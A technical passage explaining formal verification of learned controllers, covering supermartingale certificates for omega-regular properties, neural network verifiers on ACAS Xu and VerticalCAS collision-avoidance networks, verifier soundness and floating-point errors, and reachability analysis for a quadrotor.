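The method uses a deterministic *Streett automaton*, in which each state and input lead to exactly one next state, unlike in some Büchi automata. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs of sets (A, B), and for every pair, a run must either visit A only finitely often or visit B infinitely often. The patrolling task needs only one pair. A contains every state, and B contains the states in which the robot is at the charger and has never entered the stairwell.

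The certificate, called a *Streett supermartingale*, needs a set I that contains the initial state and that the system never leaves. For each pair, it also needs a function V that is never negative on I, and constants ε and M above zero, such that:

- E[V(next)] ≤ V(x) − ε, for every x in I that is in A but not in B;
- E[V(next)] ≤ V(x) + M, for every x in I that is in B;
- E[V(next)] ≤ V(x), for every other x in I.

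E[V(next)] is the expected value of V at the next state. If these conditions hold for every pair, the system satisfies the formula with probability one.

V must fall by at least ε per step on average while the robot is away from the charger, and may rise by up to M at the charger. As with the pendulum's certificate, V cannot keep falling forever, so the robot must keep returning to the charger. The same conditions keep the stairwell out of I, because a robot that enters the stairwell can never visit B again.

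Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, extend this to tasks that succeed with a probability below one. The system may now leave I, and one more non-negative function, V₀, bounds the probability that it does:

- E[V₀(next)] ≤ V₀(x), for every x in I;
- V₀(x) ≥ 1, for every x outside I.

V₀ is a barrier certificate that never rises on average, so the probability of ever leaving I is at most V₀(x₀), where x₀ is the initial state. The other functions guarantee the task as long as the system stays in I, so the task succeeds with probability at least 1 − V₀(x₀).

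Suppose the robot starts in a corridor, five paces from the charger and five paces from an open stairwell. At each step it moves one pace towards the charger with probability 0.7 and one pace away with probability 0.3. Once it reaches the charger, it patrols a closed ward, where every round takes 20 steps and ends at the charger.

Let I be everything except the stairwell. In the corridor, V can be the distance to the charger, which falls by 0.4 per step on average. In the ward, V can be the number of steps left in the round, which falls by 1 per step. The conditions then hold with ε = 0.4 and M = 20. For V₀, we can use

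V₀(x) = ( (7/3)ˣ − 1 ) / ( (7/3)¹⁰ − 1 )

at x paces from the charger, and 0 in the ward. Its expected value stays the same from one step to the next. It is 1 at the stairwell and about 0.014 at the start, so the robot patrols safely forever with probability at least 0.985.

All the danger in this example comes from the first trip. If every round of the ward also carried a small independent risk of falling, a guarantee could cover only a finite horizon, as with the heated room.

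In tests of the 2024 method, one formula had the same form as the robot's, requiring a temperature to fall to 30 or below infinitely often and never exceed 60. The program found V and I in 29 seconds. In other tests it also found the controller, and every search took less than 30 seconds. But the systems were small, such as heated rooms and random walks with piecewise linear dynamics, and the controllers had only a few adjustable numbers.

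The 2025 method can also give an upper bound on the probability of success by certifying the negated formula. In one example, a gambler starts with 50 euros and wins or loses one euro per round, winning with probability 0.51. The probability that the gambler's money eventually stays at 100 or more without first falling below 10 is between 0.80 and 0.81. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presents a certificate for the same class of properties, based on a different type of automaton.

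### If the task succeeds, must a certificate exist?

A type of certificate is *complete* if one exists whenever the property holds. Streett supermartingales are not complete. *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. Whenever the gambler is in debt, the casino uses a coin slightly biased against them. The property to verify is that the gambler eventually stays in debt forever.

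The answer is yes, with probability one. In a fair game, any fortune eventually falls below zero, and each time the gambler falls into debt, he has a fixed chance of never getting out, about 18 per cent if the biased coin wins 45 per cent of the time. But the expected time for a fair game to reach debt is infinite. A Streett supermartingale would have to fall by ε per step on average while the gambler was solvent, which would make this time finite, so none exists. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, had already identified the exact condition for one to exist, which is that the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B must be finite.

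Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues avoid this limit by adding a set J for each pair, which lies inside I and outside A. In the casino, A is solvency, B is empty and J is debt. The certificate must prove three things:

- from every state in J, the probability of returning to A is at most some fixed number below 1;
- from every state in I, the system reaches B or J, or leaves I, with probability one;
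- the system stays in I forever with at least the required probability.

To visit A infinitely often but B only finitely often, the system would have to escape from J infinitely often or leave I. The probability that it escapes from J infinitely often is zero.

A separate function proves each part. For the second part, the function must not rise on average and must have some chance of falling by a minimum amount at each step, but it need not fall by a fixed amount on average. In the casino, the gambler's wealth plus one meets this condition because it stays the same on average and falls by 1 with probability one half.

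These certificates are complete for properties that hold with probability one. For a property that holds with a lower probability p, certificates can prove any lower bound below p, but not always p itself. In one of the 2025 examples, a gambler with 10 euros and a 0.51 chance of winning each round has a 0.6703 probability of ever going broke. As the set I grows, the lower bound on this probability rises from 0.62 to 0.66 and then to 0.6702.

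The completeness result assumes a *time-homogeneous Markov chain*, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and doesn't change over time. A robot following a fixed policy in an unchanging environment can be modeled this way. The result also requires a countable set of states, such as the whole numbers, whereas a robot whose position is a real number has uncountably many. For such a robot, the paper proves that suitable sets I and J exist, but not that functions of this kind can always prove the second part. It is also an open question whether the result extends to systems whose policy is still to be chosen.

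### Finding a certificate

Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but the certificate may have no simple formula, and programs usually search only among functions of a chosen form. The 2024 algorithm will find a polynomial certificate if one of the chosen degree exists, but this is computationally feasible only for small problems, so the tests used linear functions. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that relaxing the requirement that V is never negative makes such searches succeed substantially more often.

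Reinforcement learning may offer another way to obtain a certificate. Many of its algorithms estimate a *value function*, the expected total of future rewards under a given policy, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some γ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, a value function can be turned into a Streett supermartingale.

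For the patrolling robot, the reward is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. No value U(x) can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the function

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(x)

is never negative. Away from the charger there is no immediate reward, so U(x) = γ E[U(next)]. U therefore rises on average by (1/γ − 1) U(x) at each step, and W falls by the same amount. If the robot needs at most H steps on average to reach the charger from anywhere in I, the fall is always at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this is about 0.0037. The limit on the average return time is an extra assumption, which the casino would not meet.

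For other kinds of formula, this reward design also requires knowing which states the system can enter without ever visiting A or B afterwards. A second design rewards visits to B and penalises visits to the rest of A. Both designs need a set I from another source, but the second otherwise needs only the formula.

Abate, Contro and colleagues tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid, where a robot moves in the intended direction two thirds of the time and slips sideways otherwise. One of the eight formulas requires the robot to visit two places infinitely often and never enter a hole. For each formula, the certificate passed the check for a policy that succeeds with probability one and failed for a policy that does not. In the patrol task, the second policy succeeded with probability 0.83.

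These were finite models with exactly computed value functions, and an ordinary model checker also handled them easily. Abate, Contro and colleagues left neural networks and continuous states to future work and knew of no method that learned omega-regular certificates from data.

A neural network would only approximate the value function. An engineer could still check the certificate's conditions directly, and if they held throughout I, the guarantee would be valid however the function was obtained. In a continuous space, this check could require a fine mesh, as it did for the pendulum. If the check failed, the engineer would not know whether the policy or the approximation was at fault.

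## Aircraft collision avoidance: checking the network and checking the flight

One of the most studied learned controllers in formal verification is a set of 45 small neural networks that determine when an uncrewed aircraft should turn. They come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for such aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and used dynamic programming to compute the best advisory for each situation, much as value iteration found the best heater setting for each temperature. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, recount that the resulting table was very large, so researchers trained networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space.

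The system can issue five advisories. "Clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft on its course, and the other four are weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. Once a second, the system selects one of the 45 networks according to the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the two aircraft's speeds. Six layers of 50 on-off units turn these into five scores, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

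A network only approximates the table it learned from, and it could be wrong at any input. In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues specified ten properties that the networks should have and built a tool, Reluplex, to check them. Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must command a turn. Reluplex checks this by testing whether "clear of conflict" can have the lowest score for any input in a given range.

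### How a verifier decides a property

A network with one input and two units is enough to show the method. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the output be

y = max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

We want to prove that y is always below 0.6.

The simplest approach bounds each unit separately. The first term is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 1. This bound is too weak because it combines the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, although no single x produces both.

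Linear bounds keep track of x. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. For the other unit, max(0, z) is never below αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 1/4,

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75

No other slope gives a better bound, and 0.75 is still too high. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases:

- If x ≥ 0, the first unit is on and its output is exactly x. With α = 1/2, y ≤ x − (2x − 1)/2 = 0.5.
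- If x < 0, the first unit is off and its output is 0, so y ≤ 0.

Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the property.

*Branch and bound* repeats these steps on a larger scale. The verifier bounds the output in each case and splits any case it can't yet prove. It stops early if it finds an input that violates the property. According to Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 verification competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds for many cases at once on a graphics processor and tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. Another tool, PyRAT, can split the input ranges of small networks and the on-off states of units in larger ones.

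Once the verifier has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is a linear function and a linear program gives the exact answer. The method is therefore complete, at least in exact arithmetic. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the method is practical only if the bounds are tight enough to settle most cases after a few splits.

### Why some networks remain hard

Verifying properties of this kind is *NP-complete*. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the instance's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

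The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns logic problems of a type called 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause gets one unit. For the clause above, a suitable unit is

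max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c))

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds.

The network must also rule out intermediate inputs such as 0.5. The small example above can do this with two more units per variable, because for inputs from 0 to 1 its output y is zero only at the two ends. Finding an input that makes all these quantities zero then solves the logic problem, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every 3-SAT problem.

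Networks that steer aircraft need not resemble logic problems, and tools now verify them much faster. The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition posed 186 questions about these networks, allowing 116 seconds for each. It covered four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, answered every question, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. They usually took no more than a few seconds, and one of the slowest questions took them between 13 and 18 seconds.

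Property 3 holds for 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover situations where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or longer. In those situations an intruder directly ahead is not yet a reason to turn, and the original study left these three networks out. A counterexample can therefore result from a property that is too broad rather than from an error in the network.

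The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

Verification questions about image classifiers concern small changes to one picture, such as slightly different brightness in some pixels. Most units stay either on or off across all these changes, so few need to be split into cases. Some ACAS Xu properties cover a large part of the network's input space, and verifying properties that broad would be infeasible for a network with 138 million parameters.

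### From one advisory to a whole flight

The formal version of property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, a turn of 3 degrees per second comes far too late to prevent a collision. The aircraft could therefore collide even if the network satisfies the property for every input in the range, because the property does not cover the earlier advisories that led to this position.

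Bak and Tran examined the closed loop instead. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Real conditions would be much harder, so the system should at least be safe under these.

The method slightly changes the controller so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each decision, which leaves the network with only finitely many different inputs. The program can then find the network's output for a grid cell by running the network once. It doesn't need bounds on the output, and the method works for a network of any size or design.

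The search then runs backwards from the collisions, defined as states in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation. A grid with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees divides these states into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, the program computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the states in which the network would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision, then takes another step back. If no states remain, that group of collisions cannot happen. If the search reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

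The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran reran the flights from those starting states with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder is catching up from behind, and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back. Developers often judge such systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

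A third encounter, lasting 159 seconds, suggests a possible cause. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft. At that moment the intruder's direction, which is one of the network's inputs, jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, from one end of its range to the other, although the real situation has hardly changed.

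### What simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations under the same assumptions, in batches of 1.5 million, the number the developers had used to assess the original networks. For aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and their vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. At that rate, a single batch would show no collisions about 93 per cent of the time.

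An engineer who relied on the simulations might also have wrongly concluded that only slow aircraft were at risk. In 150 million simulated same-altitude encounters, no aircraft that collided was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second.

The method can also prove safety under narrower conditions. It checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and ruled out every collision for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But those speeds, which start at about 1,100 kilometres per hour, are faster than an airliner cruises. With the original networks, the search found a collision at speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

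The proof also applies only to the controller with rounding, so an aircraft would have to carry out the same rounding in flight. The analysis checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Searching backwards with a rounded controller takes much less computation than building a finite abstraction of the original one. An earlier abstraction of a similar system used smaller networks and fixed each aircraft at a single speed, but still needed 74 million cells and 227 processor hours. For the same two speeds, the backward search proved the rounded ACAS Xu controller safe in 61 seconds.

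### When the pilot responds differently

VerticalCAS is a related system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Their inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the climb rate of the pilot's aircraft and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally. VerticalCAS is a test case in the yearly ARCH competition, which also includes systems such as a quadrotor with twelve state variables.

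In this model, a pilot advised to climb may accelerate upward at anything from a quarter to a third of g, the acceleration of gravity. Some tools cannot analyze all the possible choices, so the rules let them assume either the middle response every time or the worst one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

At the start, the aircraft is 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending, and the two will meet horizontally in 25 seconds. During the next ten seconds, it must never come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* on neural network control systems, give these results for the tool CORA:

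| Initial descent rate | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| 22.5 ft/s | verified | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

Each case took less than 0.2 seconds. Only one of the four descent rates passes with the worst response, and two pass with the middle one.

However, the violations in the last two rows do not show a flaw in the networks, because no advisory could have prevented them. The strongest acceleration in the model is g/3, or 10.7 feet per second squared. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is 108.9 feet above it after one second of upward acceleration at this rate and 99.5 feet above it after two. An aircraft that starts at 133 feet, descending at 28.5 feet per second, is 97.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds of the same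 acceleration.

The case of 22.5 feet per second is more informative because it passes or fails depending on the pilot's response. If the aircraft starts at 129 feet, the weakest response to a climb advisory takes it down to about 98 feet above the intruder, while the middle response keeps it more than 102 feet above. No check of the network alone would reveal this difference, because the network and its advisory are the same for both responses.

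The requirement is also stricter than avoiding a collision. After ten seconds the aircraft are still 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation means they came too close in altitude, not that they nearly collided. A verified case covers only these ten seconds, not the moment when the aircraft pass.

### Carrying a proof over to a network

To get a guarantee with no time limit, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start with a proof that involves no neural network. Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about programs that control physical systems. A typical statement has the form

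safe start → [ ( choose a permitted action ; let the machine move )* ] no collision

The star means the steps in parentheses repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean what follows holds after every possible run. The rule for permitted actions is called a *control envelope*, and it usually allows many different actions in the same state. For a car behind another, the envelope always permits full braking but permits accelerating only if the gap is large enough.

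An engineer proves such a statement using a theorem prover like KeYmaera X. As in the cruise control example with no time limit, the proof requires an invariant, a condition that every permitted action preserves.

Now replace "choose a permitted action" with the network. If the network always picks an action that the envelope permits, every run of the new system is also a possible run of the old one, and the old proof covers it. It is therefore enough to show that

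for every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action is a permitted one

This question, like property 3 of ACAS Xu, concerns a single decision of the network. Engineers wrote property 3 as a plausible rule, but this condition comes from a proof about the physical motion, so satisfying it makes the closed loop safe for unlimited time.

The condition is harder to check than property 3. Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so the condition contains polynomials, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. It also combines many cases with "and" and "or". For one aircraft example, writing out all the combinations could have produced up to 39 trillion queries. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm, Mosaic, that divides the input space into regions and checks each region once, which reduced the number to about 19,000.

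Within each region, Mosaic replaces the polynomials with linear approximations and passes the resulting problem to an existing verifier, nnenum. The approximations can produce false alarms. But a network of on-off units is linear near any suspected counterexample, so an exact solver can check the original polynomial condition there without analyzing the whole network. The combined method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic.

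They applied it to VerticalCAS networks with 270 units each, more than the 100 in the competition's version. They based the envelope on an earlier proof about collision avoidance. The intruder flew level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the other aircraft, and the two were 6 to 40 seconds from meeting.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | none |
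| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

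Listing every region that contains a counterexample took most of the time for the unsafe networks. Finding the first one took between about 2 and 83 minutes. In one encounter, an aircraft is climbing on the system's advice when the network's advice changes to descend, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

The system can still be unsafe despite the "safe" results for two networks, because another network takes over as soon as the advisory changes, and it may be one of the six unsafe ones. Like the earlier proof, the analysis leaves out "clear of conflict" advisories. A partial search found counterexamples even for the two safe networks when the intruder was climbing or descending.

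A counterexample, too, shows only that the network takes an action outside the envelope in a state that satisfies the invariant. That state might never occur in flight, or the envelope might be stricter than necessary. The encounter above removes this doubt for one network, but a list of regions alone does not.

Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to a network they had trained to steer a Zeppelin in wind. The network performed very well on average, and testing had found no problems, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not handle certain unlikely gusts.

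The main drawback is that someone must first find an envelope and prove it safe. For cars and aircraft, engineers can draw on decades of control theory, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) continues this work for neural networks that drive cars. If no one has yet described a machine's safe behaviour in formulas, there is no existing proof to reuse.

### When the verifier is wrong

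All these proofs depend on the verifier being correct, and verifiers have errors too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. NeuralSAT gave 94 and nnenum gave 58. Agate, a new tool, gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug.

These counts include cases where a tool correctly reported a violation but did not supply a valid counterexample. The totals do not separate these mistakes, which waste an engineer's time, from false proofs, which could put an unsafe controller into service. The VerticalCAS proofs relied on an earlier version of nnenum, so the 58 errors do not refute them, but the errors are a reason to check the proofs with a second tool.

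One source of errors is *floating-point arithmetic*. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. With 32-bit numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum has too many digits to store exactly. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Many verifiers model the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but use rounded arithmetic for their own calculations.

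Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. They searched for images very close to the point where a verifier's result changes from "robust" to "not robust". Tiny rounding errors there made the network misclassify an image that the verifier had certified as robust. They also constructed networks that made another type of verifier give wrong results.

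A verifier can allow for its own rounding by always rounding its bounds outwards, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is not enough to verify a deployed network. Such bounds contain the result in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network's output also depends on the precision of the numbers and the order in which the hardware adds them. On some hardware, this order varies from run to run. They built networks that detect these features and behave differently once deployed, and none of the verifiers they tested caught this.

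Someone has to build such a network on purpose. For an ordinary controller, an engineer can prove the property with a margin, for example that the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the lowest score by more than the largest possible rounding error. This requires a reliable bound on that error for every order of operations the hardware might use. A margin also doesn't help with a network from an untrusted supplier, which could amplify rounding errors beyond any useful margin.

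### Catching false proofs

False proofs are hard to detect because, when a tool reports that a property holds, usually nobody knows the right answer. The organisers can mark the report as wrong only if someone produces a counterexample. In the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions and received full marks, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark's designers had removed questions with easily found counterexamples, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

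SoundnessBench addresses this by planting counterexamples in some of its questions. These are inputs that violate the property but that standard search methods are unlikely to find, so a tool that reports a proof for one of those questions must be wrong. The 2026 edition had 60 questions. CORA proved 14 properties and made no claim about the other 46, which loses points but is sound. α,β-CROWN also proved 14 and found 45 counterexamples, but it made its only error of the main competition on this benchmark, which its own developers had designed. NeuralSAT made eight errors.

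Vibecheck had the best score on SoundnessBench, with 14 proofs, 39 counterexamples and no errors. It also came second overall and gave no wrong answers in the main competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also led the closed-loop study of ACAS Xu, created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The lack of errors is evidence of the tool's quality, but it could still give wrong answers on problems that weren't tested.

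The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the property's limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Now the input must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still receives its points, but the result does not count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, since the standard program also rounds its numbers.

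### Proofs that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network on it. To make a finding that the property holds checkable too, a *proof-producing verifier* outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check.

For the small network above, the proof consists of the split at x = 0 and a few multipliers. When x ≥ 0, y = x − c, where c is the output of the second unit and is at least 0 and at least 2x − 1. Multiplying both bounds by 1/2 and adding them gives c ≥ x − 1/2, so y ≤ 1/2, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6. In the other case, y = −c, which cannot be positive. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the sums are right, which it can do with exact fractions, regardless of how the verifier found the split and the multipliers.

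*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to produce such proofs. On ACAS Xu, Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases and took little longer than before.

Larger problems take longer to check because the proof needs an entry for every case that the verifier closed. If a run on an ACAS Xu network ends with 100,000 cases and each needs 900 multipliers, about three per unit, the proof contains 90 million numbers. The checker has to process all of them in exact arithmetic, which is much slower than the rounded arithmetic of a graphics processor. Marabou also uses a slower method than the tools that now win the competition. Those tools get much of their speed from rounded arithmetic, so their bounds may need correcting before they can serve as exact proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe making proofs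 compulsory as a longer-term goal.

A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it usually describes the network in exact arithmetic, so engineers must separately bound the rounding errors of the aircraft's onboard computer.

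## A twelve-state quadrotor: computing every reachable state

The competition that includes VerticalCAS also has a quadrotor with twelve state variables: three each for position, velocity, angle (roll, pitch and yaw) and speed of rotation. The controller is a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units. Every 0.1 seconds it reads the state and sets the thrust and two turning forces.

In the benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the quadrotor starts level and is not rotating. Initially, it is within 0.4 metres of the origin along each axis and moving at no more than 0.4 metres per second along each. It must reach a height between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stay there, over a horizon of 5 seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions.

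A finite abstraction with only ten cells per variable would have a trillion cells. The competition's tools instead compute the *reachable set*, which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. If the whole reachable set lies in the height band, so does every run. Tools usually cannot compute this set exactly, so they compute a larger set guaranteed to contain it, called an *over-approximation*. If the larger set meets the requirement, this proves the controller correct. If it does not, the tool may return "unknown", because the quadrotor might be unable to reach the offending states.

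### Carrying a set through the loop

The simplest shape for such a set is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. But boxes can grow even when the true set does not. Suppose two variables each lie between −1 and 1, forming a square, and the system rotates this square by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the original. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but a tool that fits a new box around the previous one's rotation at each step ends up with a box 16 times as wide.

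A *zonotope* avoids this problem. It has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_q, called generators, and contains every point of the form

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q, with each β between −1 and 1

A program can compute the exact result of rotating a zonotope, or applying any other linear map to it, by applying the map to the centre and to each generator. A zonotope with 12 variables and 200 generators takes only 2,412 numbers to store.

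Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, describe the method behind the tool CORA. It repeats four steps for each decision of the network:

1. Pass the set of possible states through the network to get a set of possible commands.
2. Join the two sets, keeping track of which commands go with which states.
3. Compute where the machine can go in the next 0.1 seconds while the command stays constant.
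4. Drop the command and start again with the new set of states.

Whether a proof succeeds can depend on the record kept in step 2. In a one-variable system x(k+1) = x(k) + u with the controller u = −0.5x, the state halves at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that stores only these two ranges must allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, so its next range for x is −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is −58 to 58, although the true state is within 0.001 of zero. A zonotope stores the state as β and the command as −0.5β, with the same β in both, so their sum is 0.5β and the result is exact.

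### Where the extra width comes from

The network and the equations of motion are both nonlinear, so the tools have to approximate them. For an on-off unit whose input x lies between −1 and 1, a zonotope can enclose the output as 0.5x + 0.25, plus an error between −0.25 and 0.25. Kochdumper and colleagues instead use a quadratic, 0.25x² + 0.5x + 0.25, whose error lies between −0.25 and 0, a range half as wide. The result is a *polynomial zonotope*, which also allows powers and products of the factors β and can therefore have curved sides. The quadrotor's network has smooth, S-shaped units, for which the method can fit a quadratic to ten points on the curve and add a bound on the remaining error.

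Another way to bound a network's output is to use linear functions of its inputs, as the verifiers for ACAS Xu do. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) explains that a forward calculation encloses each layer separately, and the errors add up. The CROWN method instead works backwards from the output and takes the later layers into account, which often gives much tighter bounds for moderately more computation.

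Many tools use *Taylor models* to compute the motion between two decisions. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. This interval carries over from step to step and can grow quickly.

The errors from one step become part of the starting set for the next. For smooth functions, the error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the set's width. Suppose the true motion halves the set at every step and the approximation adds the square of its half-width w:

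next w = 0.5w + w²

If w starts at 0.4, it shrinks to 0.36 and then towards zero. If it starts at 0.6, it grows to 0.66 and exceeds 80 by the seventh step. The controller is equally good in both cases, but the second set is too wide for the method. Splitting that set into two halves with w = 0.3 works because each half shrinks.

Splitting takes a lot of computation when many variables are uncertain. Six of the quadrotor's variables start with a range of values, so halving each range gives 64 pieces and dividing each into ten gives a million.

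Each hidden unit of the network adds a generator to the zonotope at every decision, so the quadrotor's 192 hidden units would add 9,600 over 50 decisions. To limit memory use, tools merge generators from time to time, which introduces further error by enlarging the set and losing some of the links between variables.

### Results for the quadrotor

Four tools took part in 2026, and the organisers ran them all on the same kind of server. CORA proved the quadrotor case in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models, took 3,466 seconds and had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues reported almost the same times for 2025, with 30 seconds for CORA and 3,485 for CROWN-Reach.

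CROWN-Reach made 512 of its 1,024 pieces by dividing each of the three position ranges into eight. The quadrotor's equations of motion do not depend on its position, so position can affect its motion only through the network. The difficulty therefore probably comes from the network and the way its bounds combine with the motion.

JuliaReach could not prove the case, although its simulations suggested that the controller works. It succeeded only when each of the six ranges was 100 times narrower, from −0.004 to 0.004. Covering the original set would require 100⁶, or a trillion, pieces of that size. At about 10 seconds each, they would take one machine some 300,000 years. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the motion and zonotopes for the network, and Kochdumper and colleagues note that it loses dependencies when it converts between the two.

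The table gives 2026 results for three of the tools. The fourth, immrax, used a different model of the controller.

| Case | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Airplane | 12 | violated, 7 s | violated, 6 s | violated, 2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | proved, 5 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 7 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
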